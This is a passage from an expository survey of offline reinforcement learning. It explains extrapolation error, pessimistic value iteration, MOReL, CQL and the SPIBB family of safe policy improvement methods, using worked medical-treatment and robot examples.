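Buckman and colleagues gave the pessimistic learners some help by setting the strength of the penalty through a manual search. They acknowledge that this kind of tuning requires trying policies in the environment, which a batch learner cannot do.

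They then trained neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded steps in each batch. They could test only the proximal form of pessimism because they knew of no sound way to compute a network's uncertainty. The naive learner again did well on exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal player. The pessimistic learner imitated the good player and improved on it somewhat when the data were more varied. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic learner barely beat imitation, while the naive learner came close to optimal on moderately random data. Each result is an average of only three trials, and performance swung widely during training, so the small differences mean little.

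### Standard deep algorithms on fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues had already shown how badly standard deep algorithms could fail on a fixed batch. A neural network assigns a value to every action, including those absent from the data, by generalising from whatever it has seen. They call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They tested DDPG, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it on three batches:

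1. All the experience of another DDPG learner over a million steps, with heavy random noise in its actions to make the data varied.
2. The experience of a DDPG learner that was training at the same time, so that both learned from the same records.
3. A million steps from an expert that had finished training.

In all three cases the batch learner did much worse than the learner that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With the expert's data, it soon began to prefer actions the expert never took and failed to learn the task. The second result is the most surprising, because the two learners had the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them got feedback from acting on its own mistakes.

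Their remedy, BCQ, considers only actions similar to those in the batch. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of these tests. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found the same weakness on Atari games when all the data came from one policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ did better than all of those algorithms.

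Later work changed the diagnosis. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the second experiment on 57 Atari games with an active and a passive learner. The passive learner usually failed, but it strongly overestimated values in only about 12 games. In a further test on four games, they computed the passive learner's backups from the active learner's values. This removed the overestimation, yet the passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that the root problem is that the network generalises wrongly about actions with few records, and that backups amplify it. When 10–20% of the training data came from the passive learner's own play, the gap between the learners shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished.

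The problem persists. *SMAC* (2026) describes errors in value estimates as the main problem offline methods are designed to overcome, and *RankQ* (2026) warns that overestimates of unseen actions can still make training collapse. Most current methods keep the policy close to the data, restrict the actions used in backups, or lower the values of unseen actions.

### When the data cover everything

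Some large datasets seem to make this caution unnecessary. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2019) used all the experience that DQN, a standard deep algorithm for Atari, collected while training on 60 games. Newer algorithms with no special protection against overestimation learned from these records alone and outperformed the fully trained DQN.

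In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues collected varied data by running exploration programs for a million steps in each environment without any reward, then added rewards to the records afterwards. Trained on these records, TD3, a standard algorithm related to DDPG, usually beat three methods designed for fixed data. On four tasks with a simulated walker, it did 106% better on average with these records than with those of a learner that had practised only standing. It still fell well short of the optimum at making a simulated cheetah run, probably because the exploration had missed the fast gaits.

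The amount of data alone does not explain these successes. Ostrovski and colleagues gave their passive learner a larger store of the active learner's data, which mostly delayed its decline. The first Hopper batch was also large, and it was deliberately varied. The plain estimate needs enough data on every action that might look attractive, and this condition makes the second term of the regret bound small.

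*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews a precise result for problems with few enough states and actions to count. Let d be the smallest probability, over all steps and reachable state-action pairs, that the behaviour policy visits that pair at that step. If d is above zero, the greedy rule's regret after n episodes of H steps is at most about √(H³/(n·d)), and no method, including a pessimistic one, has a better worst-case rate.

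The condition requires a lot of data, though. Suppose the robot has 100 state-action pairs, episodes of ten steps and rewards of up to 1 per step. Ignoring constants, it needs 400,000 episodes to bring the regret down to 0.5 if the data covers all pairs evenly, and 40 million if the rarest pair has a probability of one in 10,000. Pessimistic methods need good data only on the pairs that one optimal policy visits. If that policy's concentrability coefficient is 2, they need about 200,000 episodes to reach the same regret, however rare the other pairs are.

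Hospital records are unlikely to meet the stricter condition. Liu and colleagues observe that physicians seldom make decisions with a poor prognosis, so the data may contain few or no examples of them. Records from better doctors therefore contain less evidence against bad treatments.

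## Lowering the value of poorly supported actions

The main change R-Max needs to suit a fixed batch is to make the imaginary state behind every unknown action bad instead of good. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. It fits a model of the environment to the batch and, like R-Max, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. It then adds an absorbing state called HALT, which the learner can never leave and where every step gives a reward of −κ.

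| | R-Max | MOReL |
|---|---|---|
| Extra state | Every action pays Rmax and leads back to the same state | Every action pays −κ and leads back to the same state |
| What makes a pair known | K₁ recorded trials | A guarantee that the model's predicted next-state probabilities are within α of the truth |
| Where a known pair leads | Wherever the observed frequencies indicate | Wherever the learned model predicts |
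| Where an unknown pair leads | To the extra state, with certainty | To the extra state, with certainty |
| Immediate reward of an unknown pair | Rmax until the first trial, then the observed reward | Its ordinary reward |
| A policy's value in the model | At least its true value, up to estimation error | At most its true value, up to estimation error |
| Effect on the plan | Draws the learner towards unknown pairs | Keeps the learner away from them |
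| Later data | Turn unknown pairs into known ones | None arrive |

(The fifth row follows the formal definition. In their prose, Kidambi and colleagues charge the κ on the unknown pair itself, one step earlier.)

The robot that explored a building under R-Max went to an unknown door five steps away because the plan had an estimated return of 45 over 50 steps, compared with 30 for its familiar circuit. With κ = 1 and no reward for opening the door, the same plan is worth −44 in MOReL's model. The robot therefore stays on its circuit, even if the room behind the door would have given a reward of 0.9 per step.

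### How far the model can undervalue a policy

Suppose rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, and κ equals Rmax. Apart from errors in the model, a policy earns the same reward in the model as in the real environment until it first takes an unknown action. In the model, it then enters HALT and receives the lowest possible reward, −Rmax, at every step. The policy's value in the model is therefore a lower bound on its true return, up to those errors.

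The gap can be no larger than the difference between the best and worst possible futures, 2Rmax/(1 − γ), discounted from the step T at which the policy first takes an unknown action. Kidambi and colleagues show that MOReL's policy falls short of the best one by at most

2Rmax/(1 − γ) × (average of γ^T for the best policy),

plus terms for planning and estimation errors. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.98, returns run from −50 to 50. If the best policy first needs an unknown action at step 100, the expression comes to about 13. If it needs one at step 10, the figure is about 82. More records of the same kind do not reduce this loss, because they leave the same actions unknown. Kidambi and colleagues also constructed environments in which every batch method must lose nearly this much.

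The estimation terms are less reassuring. One of them is 4γ·Rmax·α/(1 − γ)², which comes to 98 if the model's probabilities are accurate to within 0.01. To bring it down to 1, they would have to be accurate to within about 0.0001 on every known pair.

### Leaving rare pairs out of the backup

Liu and colleagues get a similar effect without an extra state, by changing the Bellman backup:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max ζ(s′, a′)·Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over a′.

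The filter ζ is 1 if the pair (s′, a′) makes up at least a fraction b of the batch, and 0 otherwise. Rewards in this setting are never negative, so 0 is the worst possible value. The final policy also chooses actions by their filtered values.

In the invented sepsis example, two lucky survivals on a rare treatment made the learner switch to the wrong dose of fluids. The filter sets the rare treatment's value to 0. The learner then gives the worse state the value of its best well-recorded treatment, about 0.6, so it chooses the moderate dose again.

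The filter depends on how often a state and action occur together, whereas BCQ's filter depends only on how often the behaviour policy chose the action in that state. If only two patients reached a state and both received the same drug, that drug passes BCQ's filter because it was chosen 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested the difference on the Hopper robot with 100,000 recorded steps. BCQ learned a good policy, but its performance collapsed as training continued. The collapse did not happen when they also blocked backups from the 2% of states least typical of the batch.

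Liu and colleagues' guarantee compares the learned policy with every policy that rarely leaves the well-supported pairs. Raising the threshold b reduces the error bound, which is proportional to 1/b, but also shrinks the set of policies in the comparison. In tests on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the best threshold was higher when the data were less varied. They found it by testing several thresholds, which a hospital could not do. They also suggest a check that needs no trials, which is to compute how often the learned policy's choices pass the filter in the recorded states and lower b if too few do.

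### A penalty that shrinks with the count

A threshold of 20 makes a pair with 19 records worthless and takes a pair with 20 at face value. A graded penalty avoids this jump. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a method called pessimistic value iteration. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, it works backwards from the last step and computes

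Q̂_h(s, a) = r̂_h(s, a) + Σ P̂_h(s′ | s, a) V̂_{h+1}(s′) − Γ_h(s, a).

V̂_h(s) is the highest Q̂_h(s, a) available in state s, and the learned policy picks the action that attains it. The method replaces any negative Q̂ with 0. Apart from the discount factor, the formula for Q̂ is the optimistic formula of interval estimation with the bonus subtracted instead of added. When the states and actions are few enough to count, the penalty Γ is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the data at that step. In larger problems that describe each pair by a list of features, Γ depends on how well the data cover that combination of features, so a pair that never appears in the data can still have a small penalty.

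The penalty has to satisfy one condition. With high probability, the estimated backup (the formula without Γ) must be within Γ of the true backup, which uses the real rewards and transition probabilities but the same V̂. This must hold for all pairs and steps at once. We can then compare the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π:

1. **Every Q̂ is too low, by at most 2Γ.** The estimated backup is at most Γ above or below the true one. Subtracting Γ leaves a number between 2Γ below the true backup and exactly equal to it.
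2. **The learned policy earns at least its score.** At the last step there are no later values, so Q̂ is no higher than the real reward. At the step before, Q̂ is no higher than the real reward plus a next value that is itself too low. Continuing back to the first step, V̂₁ is at most the true value of π̂.
3. **The comparison policy beats the score by at most twice its penalties.** V̂ is the highest Q̂ in each state, so it is at least the Q̂ of the action π would take. That Q̂ is at most 2Γ below the true backup. The gap between π's true value and V̂ is therefore at most 2Γ at the current step, plus the average gap at the next step. Adding these up over the episode gives the sum of 2Γ along π's path.
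4. **Combine the two.** The score lies below the true return of π̂ and at most that sum below the true return of π, so

ρ(π) − ρ(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ E_π[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)], summed over the steps h = 1 to H.

E_π is the average over the states and actions that would occur under π in the real environment. Jin and colleagues state the result for the optimal policy, but the same steps work for any π.

Suppose a good treatment plan has two decisions, with 399 and 99 records, and β is 1. The penalties are then 0.05 and 0.1, so the learned policy falls short of the plan by at most 0.3. Roughly four times as many records for each decision would halve this bound. Adding a hundred other treatments, each with a single record that happened to show a good outcome, would not change it.

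If the learner added Γ instead of subtracting it, the same argument would give a bound of twice the uncertainty along the path of π̂, the policy it chose. This bound is useful online, where following π̂ produces data along that path, but in a fixed batch the uncertainty does not shrink.

Such bounds are often too large to be useful. For a fixed set of next-state values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of about 2.6/√N if the bound must hold for all 17,825 state-action pairs in ICU-Sepsis at 95% confidence. The penalty is 0.58 for a pair with 20 records and 0.058 for one with 2,000. Over a stay with ten decisions, each involving a pair with 2,000 records, the penalties total 0.58. The bound allows a shortfall of twice that, or 1.16, in a survival rate that cannot exceed 1.

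Yin and colleagues call this kind of penalty overly pessimistic and review one based on the variance of the outcomes. In the invented example, the moderate dose leads to states worth 0.9 and 0.6. The standard deviation of the next value is 0.14, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1. When there are enough records to estimate the variance, a penalty that uses it can be several times smaller.

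### Why data on one good policy are enough

The bound contains only the penalties that π would meet, so the batch has to cover π and nothing else. Researchers call this condition single-policy coverage. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure it with C*, the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy. If an optimal expert collected all the data, C* is 1, and it rises as other behaviour takes up more of the batch. They prove that a version of pessimistic value iteration has an average shortfall of at most about

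√( S·C* / ((1 − γ)⁵·N) )

with S states and N recorded steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. When C* is extremely close to 1, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N, which is much faster.

The greedy rule's usual guarantee requires all-policy coverage, a finite coefficient for every policy the learner might choose. In some problems, no batch can keep all these coefficients reasonably small. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With 25 doses and ten decisions, there are 25¹⁰ paths, about 95 trillion. However someone collects the data, at least one path gets no more than an equal share of it, so the largest coefficient is at least 95 trillion. The coefficient of one good path can still be small if the data come mostly from people who follow it.

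The batch need not contain complete examples of the good policy either. Jiang and Xie consider a problem with one state and two actions, in which the behaviour policy chooses at random. Over 20 steps, any particular sequence of actions appears about once in a million episodes, but each action makes up half the records. C* measures coverage of state-action pairs, so it is only 2 for a policy that always takes the same action. Similarly, a learner could assemble a good treatment plan from the records of clinicians who each got a different part of it right.

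If the data miss part of the optimal policy, the bound still applies to any policy they cover. Suppose the optimal plan saves 90% of patients but incurs penalties totalling 0.2, while a second plan saves 85% and incurs penalties of only 0.02. Comparison with the optimal plan guarantees a survival rate of only 50%, but comparison with the second plan guarantees 81%. The user doesn't need to know which plan gives the better guarantee, since both guarantees hold for the same learned policy.

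Large problems need a different construction, because a policy's coverage depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate Q-function consistent with the batch, up to statistical error. It scores each policy by the lowest return that any of these functions predicts, then picks the policy with the highest score. The guarantee again needs coverage of only one comparison policy. It also requires the candidates to include the true Q-function of every policy and, for the comparison policy, the result of a backup on any candidate. A larger set of candidates can violate this last condition more badly, so a bigger neural network is not necessarily safer.

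### Versions for neural networks

With continuous states such as joint angles, a learner cannot count how often it has seen a pair. MOReL instead trains four neural networks on the same batch, starting from different random weights, and calls a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. MOPO, from the same year, has no HALT state. As *UNIQ* (2026) summarises it, MOPO subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward:

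r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a).

*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as pessimistic value iteration with a particular choice of Γ. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), also from 2020, needs no model of the environment. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes it as penalising the Q-values of actions that the data do not support.

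Kidambi and colleagues first tested MOReL on four simulated walking robots, with a million recorded steps for each. On Hopper, the policy that collected the data scored about 1,000, and MOReL's scored 3,642. A learner that planned in the same kind of model without HALT at first did about as well as earlier batch methods, but on three of the robots its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. When the data came from an untrained random policy instead, MOReL's score fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant, a four-legged robot.

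They also reported scores on D4RL, a public benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over 12 datasets, MOReL averaged 64, CQL 55 and MOPO 37. No method scored highest on every dataset. On Hopper with a mixture of medium and expert data, MOReL scored 109 and MOPO 24, but MOPO did better than MOReL on all four datasets for a simulated cheetah. MOReL and MOPO both lower the value of uncertain actions in a learned model, so the details of the model and the penalty evidently matter a great deal.

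Newer work focuses on those details. MOBILE, a 2023 method, samples possible next states and bases the penalty on the uncertainty in their values. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation* found that the noise in such sampled estimates causes practical problems in training, and proposes computing the penalty without sampling. *UNIQ* points out that the scale of disagreement between networks differs from task to task, so the same λ can be mild in one and severe in another. It uses conformal calibration, a statistical technique that sets the scale from observed errors. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiP3, which avoids choosing a single λ by treating predicted return and uncertainty as separate goals and producing a range of policies, from cautious to bold. Someone still has to choose one of these policies, and the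 batch alone gives little basis for the choice.

### When the penalty is wrong or too large

The proof of pessimistic value iteration requires Γ to cover the actual error. Counts can guarantee this, but disagreement between neural networks cannot, because networks with the same design and data may extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong answer. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* warns that both the predicted return and the predicted uncertainty may be wrong outside the data, especially when coverage is limited. A pessimistic learner relies on the penalty most there. If Γ is too small for even one attractive action, the second step of the proof fails, and the learned policy may earn less than its score.

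The weight of the penalty is a separate difficulty. Suppose one action has averaged 0.5 over 10,000 records and another 0.8 over 400. With a penalty of β/√N, their scores are 0.5 − 0.01β and 0.8 − 0.05β. The learner picks the better action if β is below 7.5 and the worse one if it is above. Theory is a poor guide to the right value. In the algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse for one-step problems, the constant used in the proof makes β about 94 here at 95% confidence, and the learner would choose the worse action. People therefore tune β or λ, usually through trials that a batch learner cannot make. (Laroche and colleagues found that RaMDP, an older method that subtracts a penalty from the reward, was also sensitive to its weight.)

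As β grows, the averages matter less, and the rule eventually chooses whichever action has the most records. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, in a one-step problem with a single state, the expected loss from picking the most frequent action falls exponentially with the number of records if the best action makes up more than half the batch. If the best action makes up less than half, the same rule can fail however large the batch is. They also prove that no single setting of the penalty achieves the best possible rate in both cases, so the learner would need to know how good the behaviour policy was to choose the right setting.

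### A high score can still lose to the baseline

Pessimistic value iteration chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed return. That policy can be worse than the one already in use, even if every penalty is correct. Suppose 196 patients were in the same state. Doctors gave 100 of them the standard dose, and 60 survived. They split the other 96 evenly among 24 alternative doses, and three of the four patients on each dose survived. Assume these are also the true survival rates.

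With a penalty of 1/√N, the standard dose scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and each alternative scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The learner therefore gives everyone the standard dose and saves 60% of patients, while the doctors' baseline mixture saves 132 of 196, or 67%. The records contain good evidence for the mixture, because errors in the 24 small samples largely cancel out when averaged. Penalizing each dose separately leaves out this effect and gives the mixture a score of 0.38. A method that scored the new policy by its difference from the baseline, instead of by its own worst case, could use this evidence.

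When π is the baseline, the bound for pessimistic value iteration limits the loss, but the limit is small only if the data cover everything the baseline does. In this example the limit is 0.59. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, given enough data from the behaviour policy, MOReL's loss against that policy is at most its planning error plus a term that shrinks to zero as the batch grows. The number of episodes required grows with 1/d², where d is the share of the rarest pair the behaviour policy uses. If that pair accounts for one decision in a thousand, 1/d² is a million. Liu and colleagues have a similar result for problems with few enough states and actions to count. It requires their threshold b to be no higher than the share of the rarest pair. The permitted loss grows with 1/b, so one rare treatment can make the guarantee a thousand times weaker.

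## Keeping to the baseline where data are thin

In the example of the 196 patients, each of the 24 alternative doses had only four records. With a threshold of five records, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) leaves the share of patients on each of those doses unchanged. Everyone else can only get the standard dose, so SPIBB keeps the doctors' mixture of doses and saves 67% of patients instead of 60%.

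*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) classifies SPIBB as one of the methods that restrict which policies the learner may choose without changing the value estimates.

An ideal method would consider every environment consistent with the data and find the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline. Marek Petrik and colleagues proved in 2016 that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general. Laroche and colleagues made the problem manageable by searching only among policies whose advantage over the baseline can be measured from the data.

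### The algorithm step by step

SPIBB needs the batch, the baseline policy and a count threshold, N∧.

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the batch, and build the estimated model.
2. Put every pair with fewer than N∧ records into the "bootstrapped set". (The name refers to leaning on the baseline, not to the statistical technique of resampling.)
3. Compute the baseline's Q-values in the estimated model.
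4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every action in the bootstrapped set. Give all the remaining probability to the well-counted action with the highest Q-value.
5. Compute the Q-values of the resulting policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

If no action in a state appears often enough in the data, the new policy copies the baseline for every action there. Laroche and colleagues prove that the process ends with the highest estimated return of any policy that obeys the copying rule. The process takes about as long as ordinary planning in the estimated model.

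The rule changes how a backup values the next state s′. Instead of the highest Q-value there, SPIBB uses

V(s′) = Σ π_b(a′ | s′)·Q(s′, a′), summed over the rare actions, + p·max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the well-counted actions,

where p is the total probability that the baseline gives to the well-counted actions. The optimizer's curse can still affect the maximum, but only through actions with at least N∧ records.

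In the invented sepsis example, a rare treatment has an estimated value of 1 because two patients happened to survive after receiving it. Suppose doctors give it to 1% of patients in the worse state, and the best treatment with enough data saves 60% of patients there. SPIBB keeps the rare treatment at 1% and gives the other 99% of patients the best treatment with enough data, so the state's estimated value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604. The moderate dose then has an estimated value of 0.81 and the high dose 0.75, so the learner correctly keeps the moderate dose.

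Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as pessimistic, "the flip side of *optimism in the face of uncertainty*". They also compare it to a KWIK learner that relies on the baseline wherever its own knowledge is insufficient. Like R-Max, SPIBB uses a count to separate known pairs from unknown ones. Its pessimism restricts what the learner can do, rather than assigning the lowest plausible value. The rare treatment's estimate stays at 1 throughout, but SPIBB doesn't let the learner act on it.

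### What the safety theorem promises

Let π be the policy that SPIBB returns, and let ρ̂ denote a policy's return in the estimated model. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, π meets the safe improvement criterion with a slack of

ζ = (4·Vmax/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − [ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_b)].

The square root is the proof's limit on the error in a well-counted pair's transition probabilities, summed over all next states. Quadrupling N∧ halves this limit. The limit has to hold for every pair at once, which introduces the product S·A, and for every possible set of next states, which introduces 2^S. Since ln(2^S) is about 0.69·S, the threshold N∧ needed for a given slack grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

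The factor in front converts errors in the model into errors in return. Vmax is an upper limit on the size of any return, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. If the model's error is at most e, the estimated value of any allowed policy is within 2e·Vmax/(1 − γ) of the truth. The theorem compares the new policy with the baseline, and both values are estimated, so the 2 becomes a 4. Laroche and colleagues suspect that half this factor would be enough but have not proved it.

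The final bracket is the estimated improvement. It can't be negative, because the baseline satisfies the copying rule and SPIBB picks the best policy that does. If the estimated improvement is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real gain. That seldom happens, because the first term is usually very large. For a problem with only 25 states, Scholl and colleagues calculate that a useful guarantee needs a threshold of more than a million.

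The theorem can cover a policy that still takes actions with too little data because the proof treats those actions, which the policy copies from the baseline, as part of the environment. Suppose doctors give a rare drug to 1% of the patients who get worse after a moderate dose of fluids, and the new policy does the same. The records of the moderate dose already include patients who got the drug, in about the right proportion. The learner can therefore estimate the value of the dose together with what usually follows it, without evaluating the drug separately.

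This argument holds only if the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a random policy instead, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was not completely safe with the smallest batches and thresholds.

### An example with three treatments

Suppose 100 patients in the same state each received one of three treatments, after which the episode ended. Ninety received A, and half of them recovered, for an average reward of 0.5. Nine received B, with an average of 0.6. One received C and recovered, for an average of 1.0. The baseline chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

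The greedy rule picks C. An upper confidence bound, which adds 1/√n, also picks C, which scores 2.0 against 0.93 for B and 0.61 for A. A lower confidence bound, which subtracts 1/√n, picks A, which scores 0.39 against 0.27 for B and 0 for C.

With a threshold of N∧ = 5, SPIBB leaves the probability of C at 0.01 and gives the other 0.99 to B, which has a higher average than A. With N∧ = 10, B also has too little data for its probability to change. A is then the only treatment with enough data, so it gets the remaining 0.90, and the policy is the same as the baseline.

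Now suppose A is truly worth 0.50 and B 0.55. The table shows what each policy earns if C is poor and if C is excellent.

| Rule | Policy | C truly worth 0.20 | C truly worth 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy or UCB | Always C | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| LCB | Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SPIBB, N∧ = 5 | B 0.99, C 0.01 | 0.5465 | 0.5535 |
| SPIBB, N∧ = 10 | A 0.90, B 0.09, C 0.01 (the baseline) | 0.5015 | 0.5085 |

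If C is poor, the greedy rule falls 0.30 below the baseline, while SPIBB with the lower threshold gains 0.045. If C is excellent, SPIBB gains the same 0.045 but does about 0.35 worse than the greedy rule. SPIBB's gain doesn't depend on how good C is because the new policy and the baseline both give C to 1% of patients.

SPIBB's estimate of B can still be wrong. If B were truly worth 0.40 and C 0.20, the policy for N∧ = 5 would earn 0.398, compared with 0.488 for the baseline. Nine records are not enough to rule this out, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee at such a low threshold. At 95% confidence, its first term is about 5.9, even though no policy in this problem can earn more than 1. Reducing that term to the estimated improvement of 0.09 would require a threshold of about 22,000.

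### Dropping rare actions that look bad

SPIBB copies the baseline's probability for a rare action even if the action failed every time it was recorded. Laroche and colleagues therefore also propose a relaxed version, which can lower that probability but not raise it.

Their illustration has four actions with estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only the middle two are well counted.

| Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
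|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The relaxed version goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. An action that is rare in the data gets at most its baseline probability, and the first action with enough data gets all the remaining probability.

The safety proof no longer applies, because the policy no longer takes rare actions as often as they were taken in the data. A good treatment whose only patient happened to die can now disappear from the policy. But the relaxed version was safer than the original in most of Laroche and colleagues' tests. A reasonably good baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so an action that is both rare and unsuccessful in the records is often bad. The advantage disappeared when the data came from a random policy, because the actions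 such a policy rarely takes are no more likely to be bad.

Laroche and colleagues suggest that a learner that will receive further batches may do better to keep taking the rare actions.

### A budget for departures from the baseline

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the count threshold with a budget. In their method, Soft-SPIBB, the new policy must satisfy

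Σ e(s, a)·|π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε, summed over the actions, in every state s.

Here e(s, a) is an allowance for the error in the pair's estimate, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the pair's count. Moving probability to or from a rare action therefore uses up the budget faster than moving it between common ones. The original SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for rare pairs and ε/2 for the rest.

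Nadjahi and colleagues solve the problem exactly with linear programming, or approximately with a much faster procedure. The faster procedure moves probability from the action with the lowest Q-value to the action with the largest gain per unit of e. It then repeats this with the next-worst action until it has used up the budget or can make no further improvement.

In the example with three treatments, let e be 1/√n and ε be 0.1. Moving probability from A to C gives the largest estimated gain for the share of ε it uses, even though C has only one record. The limit ε allows a move of about 0.09, so the policy becomes A 0.81, B 0.09 and C 0.10. If C's true value is 0.20, this policy earns 0.474, 0.027 less than the baseline. If C's true value is 0.90, it earns 0.545, 0.036 more than the baseline. Soft-SPIBB thus allows a small risk on C that SPIBB does not.

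The budget also limits the loss. The true change in value is the estimated change plus the errors in the estimates, each weighted by how much probability moved. If each error is within its allowance, the weighted errors total at most ε. The estimated change here is positive, so the loss is at most 0.1. Over many steps, the limit becomes ε·Vmax/(1 − γ).

For longer problems, this argument also requires that, in every state, the new policy's choices look at least as good as the baseline's, assuming the baseline takes over afterwards. One round of improvement satisfies this condition. Soft-SPIBB normally runs many rounds, and the later ones use the values of the new policy, so the condition can fail. Nadjahi and colleagues gave a second theorem for this case. It assumes that the average uncertainty at the next step is at most κ times the current uncertainty, for some κ below 1/γ.

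### The gap in the Soft-SPIBB proof

Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in ordinary situations. They first reported problems with the theory in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Suppose an action has 100 records and leads with equal probability to four states, each with one action and about 25 records. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it doubles at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows an increase of only about 5%. Two equally likely next states are enough to violate the assumption for any γ above about 0.71.

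They also checked the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used in their tests. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and batch for which the assumption held at every state-action pair. The second theorem is valid for problems that satisfy its assumption, but hardly any problems of practical interest seem to do so.

The first theorem's proof had a smaller gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to Q-values computed from the estimated model, but these are not averages of independent observations.

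The repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, instead estimates the baseline's Q-value for each state-action pair by averaging the returns that followed that pair in the data. It also requires the new policy's choices to be at least as good as the baseline's, judged by these averages, in every state and every round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is then at most ε·Gmax/(1 − γ) below the baseline's in any state, where Gmax is an upper limit on the size of a single episode's return. The proof requires the averaged returns for each pair to be independent, which is not generally true of several visits within one episode.

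In tests on two small benchmarks, with settings tuned on those benchmarks, the repaired version did slightly worse on average than the original Soft-SPIBB. Another new version, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, did best in the family, both on average and over the worst 1% of runs. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, so it can drop rare actions freely, much like the relaxed SPIBB. Neither of these two versions has a proven guarantee, though both got better results than the counterparts that do.

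### Estimating the baseline from the data

SPIBB copies probabilities from the baseline, so somebody has to know what they are. A company can read them from the code of its dialogue system, but a hospital has only the record of what its doctors did. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the frequencies in the data instead:

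π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a)/N(s),

where N(s) is the number of records that start in state s. If there are none, every action gets the same probability. In the example with three treatments, these frequencies match the true baseline exactly, but usually they differ somewhat.

The estimate adds a second term to the slack:

(2·Rmax/(1 − γ)) · √( (3·S·A + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

where N is now the number of episodes, and the total failure probability rises by 2δ′. For the robot with 100 state-action pairs, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.98, take δ′ to be 0.025. With 1,000 episodes, the extra slack is about 40, and no policy can earn more than 50. With 100,000 episodes it is about 4.

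A user can make SPIBB more cautious by raising N∧, but no setting reduces this extra term. Simão and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable, because otherwise a learner could take an empty batch, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a safe improvement over that policy. One step of their proof is rather loose, because they treat the estimated baseline as a policy that might have collected the data, even though the estimate was computed from those data.

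In random problems with 50 states, using an estimated baseline did little harm, and average results were slightly better than with the true baseline. Estimating the baseline did more harm in a simulated helicopter task, where the true baseline has an average return of 2.27. The helicopter's position and speed vary continuously, so a neural network learned to predict the baseline's actions. The table shows results over 1,000 batches of each size.

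| Method | Baseline | Average return, 3,000 steps | Runs above the true baseline | Average return, 10,000 steps | Runs above the true baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Known | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% |
| SPIBB | Estimated | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Known | 2.99 | 99% | 3.54 | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Estimated | 2.48 | 76% | 3.30 | over 99% |

With the smaller batches, the estimated baseline had a return of only 1.47. SPIBB with this estimate mostly recovered the return lost through imitation and improved little beyond that.

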